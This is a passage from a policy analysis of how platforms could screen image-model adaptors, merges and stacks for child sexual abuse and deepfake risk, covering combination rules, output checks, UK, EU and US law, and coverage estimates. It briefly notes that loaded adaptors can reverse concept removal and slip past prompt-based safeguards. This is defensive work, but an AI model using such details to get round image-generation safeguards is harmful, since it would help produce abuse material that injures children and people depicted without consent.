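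Broad labels, by contrast, can produce too many pairs to probe. If one label covers 500 adaptors and another covers 2,000, they form a million pairs. The platform would then need to use the stored scores to choose which pairs to probe, and that ranking could leave out pairs whose risk comes from how the adaptors interact.

Confirmed cases can show which part of the process failed:

- If one of the adaptors had the wrong label, the labelling system needs more training data.
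- If both labels were right but the rules did not list that combination, staff need to extend the rules.
- If the pair was on the list but too low to reach a test, the ranking or the budget is at fault.
- If the platform tested the pair and passed it, the detector missed it.

### Combining the methods and checking the results

Content labels are the better starting point for rare, serious harms, because they can be used to identify a harmful pair before it has any users. Observed use is a useful supplement, especially for finding combinations that staff did not think to list. A platform could divide its screening budget among pairs chosen by content label, pairs chosen by observed use, and pairs chosen at random.

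The random pairs show whether the selection is working. If they produce confirmed problems as often as the selected pairs do, the selection is no better than choosing pairs at random. But a clean random sample offers little reassurance about the whole collection. If 1,000 random pairs contained no harmful ones, the 3/n rule would put the upper limit on the harmful share at 0.3 percent, which is still as many as 2.8 million of the 945 million pairs.

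To measure how often screening misses banned combinations, staff could temporarily treat a harmless combination as banned, place 60 known examples among the platform's files, and count how many are selected for testing and how many the detectors flag. The two counts would show whether misses came from the selection or the detectors. If all 60 were selected and flagged, the miss rate for similar pairs would be below about 5 percent.

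Testing pairs of adaptors for CSAM also requires legal advice. Loading two adaptors because they might together produce illegal images could raise the same question of intent as searching for revealing noise samples, even if the test generates no image.

If review confirms that a pair is harmful, the platform may have no grounds to delete either file, since each may be acceptable alone. It can instead adopt a combination rule, which bars users from combining two components that are each permitted alone. The rule should identify the files by hash and also cover close copies. Otherwise, it would not apply to a re-uploaded version of either adaptor.

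## Who can see a combination, and how much a regime covers

A combination rule works only if somebody can see the combination. A hosting platform sees the files it hosts, while an online generation service sees which files a job loads and what picture it produces. When people run models on their own computers, there may be nobody else who sees any of this. A screening regime therefore has to assign each check to a party that has the information to carry it out.

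### Dividing the checks

| Party | What it can see | Checks it can make | What it cannot see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model developer | Training data and original weights | Filter the data and test the model before release | What users add later |
| Hosting platform | Files, descriptions, accounts and posted images | Screen adaptors and merges, record parents, remove files | Which files people load together after download |
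| Generation service | Prompts, components, strengths, reference images and finished pictures | Apply combination rules, remove concepts, check outputs | Work the user does on another service |
| Hotline or authorised tester | Reported images and files | Confirm cases and trace the components | Anything that nobody reports |

A company that both hosts files and generates images, as Civitai does, can connect these checks itself. Separate companies have to share information to do the same. A host could publish a short record for each file with its hash, base model, parents, content labels and screening result. A generation service could then look up each component before loading it, and screen or refuse any file without a record. Without shared records, each company may assume that the other is checking.

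In 2024, Civitai, Stability AI and other companies signed the Safety by Design commitments published by two nonprofits, Thorn and All Tech Is Human. The companies agreed to assess their own models before hosting them, to minimise the hosting of other people's models that generate CSAM, and to remove models built for that purpose. These commitments apply to models one at a time. They do not clearly cover two permitted adaptors that produce prohibited pictures only when combined, so a company could meet them without checking combinations.

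### How a combination rule works

A generation service could apply a combination rule in four steps:

1. Identify each component by its hash and look up its content labels.
2. Add the subjects that the base model can already draw and those that the prompt requests.
3. Compare every pair of subjects with a list of prohibited pairs.
4. If a pair matches, refuse the job, leave out one component, or send the finished picture to a stricter check.

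This takes very little computing. A job with k adaptors contains k(k − 1)/2 pairs, so a stack of five has only ten. The user has already chosen one combination, so the service does not have to search hundreds of millions of possible pairs in advance. It needs good labels, though, and should treat an unlabelled file as unassessed.

The rule will also stop some harmless work. If a service banned watercolour lighthouses, it would refuse a user who wanted a watercolour fishing boat but had forgotten to unload a lighthouse adaptor. A service might accept many such refusals for the most serious categories, but for milder ones it could allow the job and check the picture.

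A host that offers only downloads cannot enforce the rule, because it never sees the files in use. It could instead offer one of the two components only through a generation tool that applies the rule. This would prevent lawful users from running that component at home, so it suits a few high-risk files better than a whole collection.

### Removing concepts and checking pictures

A generation service can also weaken a concept in the model it runs, as Civitai does with concept unlearning. Civitai has used embeddings too, which are small files that change how a model responds to a prompt. 404 Media's *Civitai and OctoML Introduce Radical New Measures to Stop Abuse* describes one introduced in December 2023 to prevent Civitai's tool from generating sexual images of minors. The tool applied it automatically whenever "a prompt featuring a mature theme or keyword is detected". An adaptor can introduce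 a mature theme that the prompt doesn't mention, so a service should check the loaded components as well as the prompt when deciding whether to apply a safeguard.

If a service removes a subject from its model, whatever it loads next may undo the removal, much as adaptors reversed most of the filtering in the experiments by Creţu and colleagues. To measure this risk with a harmless subject, the service could remove its model's ability to draw lighthouses, load each of its 100 most popular adaptors in turn, and count how often the model draws a lighthouse again.

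An output check examines the finished picture, so it works the same whether the user stacked adaptors, merged weights or chained models. That makes it the most useful check for combinations that nobody predicted. However, because it runs after the model has made the picture, it can only prevent delivery. It also cannot show whether the person in a portrait consented to it.

Output checks and combination rules work well together. Suppose a combination rule stops half of the harmful jobs and an output check catches 80 percent of the rest. Together they stop

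**0.5 + (0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9**

or 90 percent. The real figure would be lower if the jobs that escaped the rule also produced pictures that were harder to classify.

A generation service can also act against the user's account. Runway's *Our Approach to Child Safety* describes continuous testing of the company's models across text, image, video and audio. The company permanently bans users who break its rule against sexual content involving children and, where appropriate, reports them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. A permanent ban makes repeated attempts harder, but it has less effect on someone who can open a new account.

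### Removal after a report

A report often concerns a picture rather than a model file, so the platform has to work out which components produced it. The picture's metadata may list them. If the platform's own tool made the picture, its job records will be more reliable than the metadata, which a user could have edited.

If one component breaks the rules on its own, the platform can remove that file, its close copies and every merge that contains it. If each component is acceptable on its own, a combination rule is a better response. If the user made the picture elsewhere, the platform can still pass the file hashes to the other company.

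Removing one component can disable many combinations. If an adaptor could form prohibited pictures with any of 2,000 others, deleting it would break all 2,000 pairs, but its lawful users would lose it too. Civitai did this broadly in 2025, when it banned models designed to depict real people. 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* reports that the company cited pressure from payment processors and new legislation. The ban removes a component of many deepfakes, whatever else a user planned to load with it, but it does not affect users who supply a person's photograph to an editing model.

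British regulations in force in 2026 also require certain services on which users share content to register with the National Crime Agency, according to Digital Watch's *National Crime Agency to receive CSEA reports*. These services must send the agency any child sexual exploitation and abuse material they detect that nobody has already reported.

On 16 November 2026, the government announced updated codes from Ofcom, the communications regulator. The codes require pornography sites to compare content with a database of known illegal material, and say that services should expel users who share CSAM and stop them from returning. The announcement, *Crackdown on child sexual abuse material* (2026), quotes the Internet Watch Foundation's head of policy, who welcomed a further responsibility to act against unknown material. These measures apply to content that users share, and the announcement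 contains no duty to screen adaptors or merges. Matching against known images would not detect a new picture made with a stack.

### The British offence and the testing defence

The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026, but its offence for image generators was not among the provisions that came into force on 29 June. The official text still marked the offence as not in force in late August. The government's factsheet explained in May that the images were already illegal to make, possess or distribute, but that models fine-tuned to produce them were not. A later order may have brought the offence into force by December 2026, so anyone who wants to rely on it then would need to check.

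The new offence prohibits making or adapting a "thing" for use in creating child sexual abuse images or in facilitating their creation. It also prohibits possessing, supplying or offering to supply such a thing. The Act defines "thing" to include a program, information in electronic form and a service. The main provision covers England and Wales, and parallel provisions cover Scotland and Northern Ireland.

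This wording could cover an assembled system whose parts are lawful, because the offence depends on what someone made or adapted the thing for and does not require illegal training data. If a person merged two ordinary adaptors to create abuse images, the merged file would be information in electronic form that they had made for that use. The same reasoning might apply to a saved stack or to a program that connects several models. The original adaptors would not become illegal when someone else combined them, since their makers had a different purpose. Courts have not yet tested this reading. The factsheet says the offence targets offenders who optimise models to create CSAM and will not criminalise AI developers.

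Two protections matter to a hosting platform. An internet service does not commit the offence by storing a user's file if it did not know what the file was and removes it promptly on finding out. A separate defence to possession or supply is narrower, because the accused must prove that they neither knew nor had cause to suspect what the item was. A flag from a detector that is right one time in 11 hardly amounts to knowledge, but a court might treat it as cause for suspicion, so a host should review flagged files. A generation service's position is less certain because it also loads and runs the files.

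The offence also covers British companies that act abroad. Directors and managers who consent to a company's offence, or connive in it, commit it too.

The Act deals with testing separately. Since 29 June 2026, the Secretary of State has had the power to create defences for authorised testers, attach conditions and charge fees. A platform cannot begin testing until ministers have made regulations and then authorised it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) expected the government to authorise only a few organisations, and planned to help the Home Office design the safeguards.

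The testing power could cover combined adaptors, merged weights and chained models, because it extends to testing whether a technology "may be used to create" prohibited material, whatever its maker intended. If the regulations keep that breadth, an authorised organisation could test an assembled system even when each part is lawful.

The same Act has a similar provision for sexual deepfakes. Its section on *Purported intimate image generators* makes it an offence to make, adapt or supply a thing for use as such a generator. The reasoning about purpose would probably apply there too.

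### The law in the European Union and the United States

A 2011 European Union directive requires member states to punish the production and distribution of CSAM, including realistic images of children who do not exist. It leaves them some discretion over private possession. The directive covers images however they are made, but not the tools for making them, so an assembled system that had produced no image would fall outside it.

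In 2024, the European Commission proposed a replacement for the 2011 directive. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) was still urging the EU to act after the first half of 2026. A platform needs advice on newer EU rules and on the law of each country where it operates, since either may go further than that directive.

Suriyakumar and colleagues point out that the US ban on attempting to generate CSAM applies even if the attempt fails. It also applies when each component is lawful, so prompting a stack to test whether it can generate CSAM carries the same legal risk as testing a single model that way.

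The appeals ruling in *United States v. Anderegg* does little to change this. *Une IA peut-elle créer des images pédocriminelles sans tomber sous le coup* (Loupia, 2026) reported the ruling on 6 September 2026, so a later article by Gullon-Scott is wrong to imply that it dates from October. Judge John Z. Lee of the Seventh Circuit invited the Supreme Court to reconsider the 1969 and 2002 precedents on which the result depended.

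The ruling is about private possession of images, so it does not settle how a court would treat a system assembled from lawful parts.

### Estimating coverage

The coverage of a regime is the share of all harm that its checks would catch. To estimate it, staff multiply three numbers for each route and add the results:

**coverage = sum of (share of harm × fraction visible × recall)**

The fraction visible is the share of a route's harm for which someone in the regime can see what they need to check. They need to see the file for direct specialisation, and the set of adaptors in use for stacking. Recall is the share of those visible cases that the checks flag.

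These figures are invented to show the method:

| Route | Share of harm | Fraction visible | Recall | Contribution to coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct specialisation | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 37.8% |
| Merging | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 4.2% |
| Stacking | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 3.0% |
| Chaining | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3% |
| **Total** | **1.0** | | | **45.3%** |

In this example, the main detector catches 90 percent of the directly specialised adaptors it examines, but the regime covers less than half of the harm.

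Real estimates would have to come from confirmed cases. Staff would trace each case to its components and record whether anybody in the regime could have seen the file or combination in time. They would assign each case to only one route, even if it involved several, so that the shares don't add up to more than 1. Tests with known harmless examples could supply the recall figures.

Small samples would leave wide margins of error. If 30 of 50 traced cases involved direct specialisation, the estimated share would be 60 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 46 to 74 percent. The sample could also be biased, because cases with intact metadata are easier to trace and people who remove metadata may prefer different routes.

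The formula also assumes that the operator acts on every correct flag. If some reviews came too late and staff stopped only 80 percent of the cases that the checks caught, the 45 percent would fall to about 36 percent.

### Which change helps most

This table shows how many percentage points the invented regime would gain from a ten-point improvement in each figure:

| Route | Fraction visible rises by 0.1 | Recall rises by 0.1 |
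|---|---|---|
| Direct specialisation | 5.4 | 4.2 |
| Merging | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Stacking | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Chaining | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Seeing more of the directly specialised files raises coverage most. One way to do this would be to persuade another host to screen its uploads. That host would probably have merges too, so the visible fraction would rise for both routes. If each rose by 0.1, coverage would rise by 6 points.

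Better detectors alone could raise coverage to only 56 percent, even with perfect recall on every route, because nobody in the regime would see the files or jobs behind the other 44 percent.

The order may change depending on how feasible each measure is. The unseen files may be on private forums whose owners will never cooperate, in which case the 5.4 points could not be gained. Persuading several generation services to apply combination rules might be easier, and would add 3 points if it raised the visible fraction of stacking from 0.3 to 0.6.

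The answer also depends on the shares of harm, which are the least certain figures. If direct specialisation caused 30 percent of the harm and stacking 50 percent, the same checks would cover only 31 percent. A ten-point rise in visibility would then add 2.7 points for direct specialisation and 2.5 for stacking, which are almost equal gains. A platform should therefore trace some confirmed cases before it spends most of its budget on one route.

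### Is partial coverage worth having?

The main argument for partial coverage is that it removes ready-made tools. The celebrity models that Hawkins and colleagues counted came from fewer than 3,000 accounts but had almost 15 million downloads, so far more people probably use such models than make them. Without a ready-made file, users have to train one or find compatible parts, adjust their strengths and discard combinations that fail, and some will give up.

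Removing a model also matters to the people it depicts. The government's factsheet on the Act describes a web page with links to models of 128 named victims of child sexual abuse, and reports that offenders sell optimised models for significant profits. Combining general-purpose adaptors would not readily replace a model of a particular victim, so a regime could reduce this harm even if it missed every such combination.

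The added effort will not stop a skilled, determined person. It may also shrink, since systems such as Stylus already choose and combine adaptors for the user. The argument is therefore strongest for casual users and for models of specific people.

Critics can reply that blocked users will go elsewhere. If d is the share of blocked harm that moves to another site, the net effect is

**net reduction = coverage × (1 − d)**

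With coverage of 45 percent and d at 0.5, the net reduction is about 23 percent. Nobody appears to have measured d for adaptors. The Internet Watch Foundation found models on a dark-web forum, which shows that other sources exist but not how many people would move to them. Some people who would download a file from a popular site may never look for it on a hidden forum.

Users may also switch methods while staying on the same site. If half of the people whom the regime blocks from using directly specialised adaptors turned to stacking, coverage would fall from 45 to 29 percent, because the regime catches only 15 percent of the harm from stacking. This is a reason to add combination rules before stacking becomes common, even if the rules contribute little at first.

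Most flags are likely to be false, so wrongful removal is a stronger objection to automatic deletion than to screening. Deletion would mainly harm people whose lawful subjects resemble prohibited ones, such as illustrators of children's books. Combination rules also cause wrongful refusals. A platform can limit the damage by holding files for review, giving reasons when safe, and letting uploaders appeal. It should also publish how many decisions it reverses.

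When a file passes screening, users, payment companies and regulators may wrongly take the word "screened" to mean that it is harmless in any combination. A more accurate label would include the category, the detector version, the date and a note that nobody had tested the file with others.

A platform could become complacent even if its labels were accurate. Suppose screening reduces harm by a net 23 percent, and the platform then dismisses the moderators who handled user reports and had been preventing 25 percent of the harm. The public would be slightly worse off than before, even though the detector worked as intended. Partial coverage is worth having if it adds to reports, output checks and investigations, but a platform that replaces them with it could lose more than it gains.
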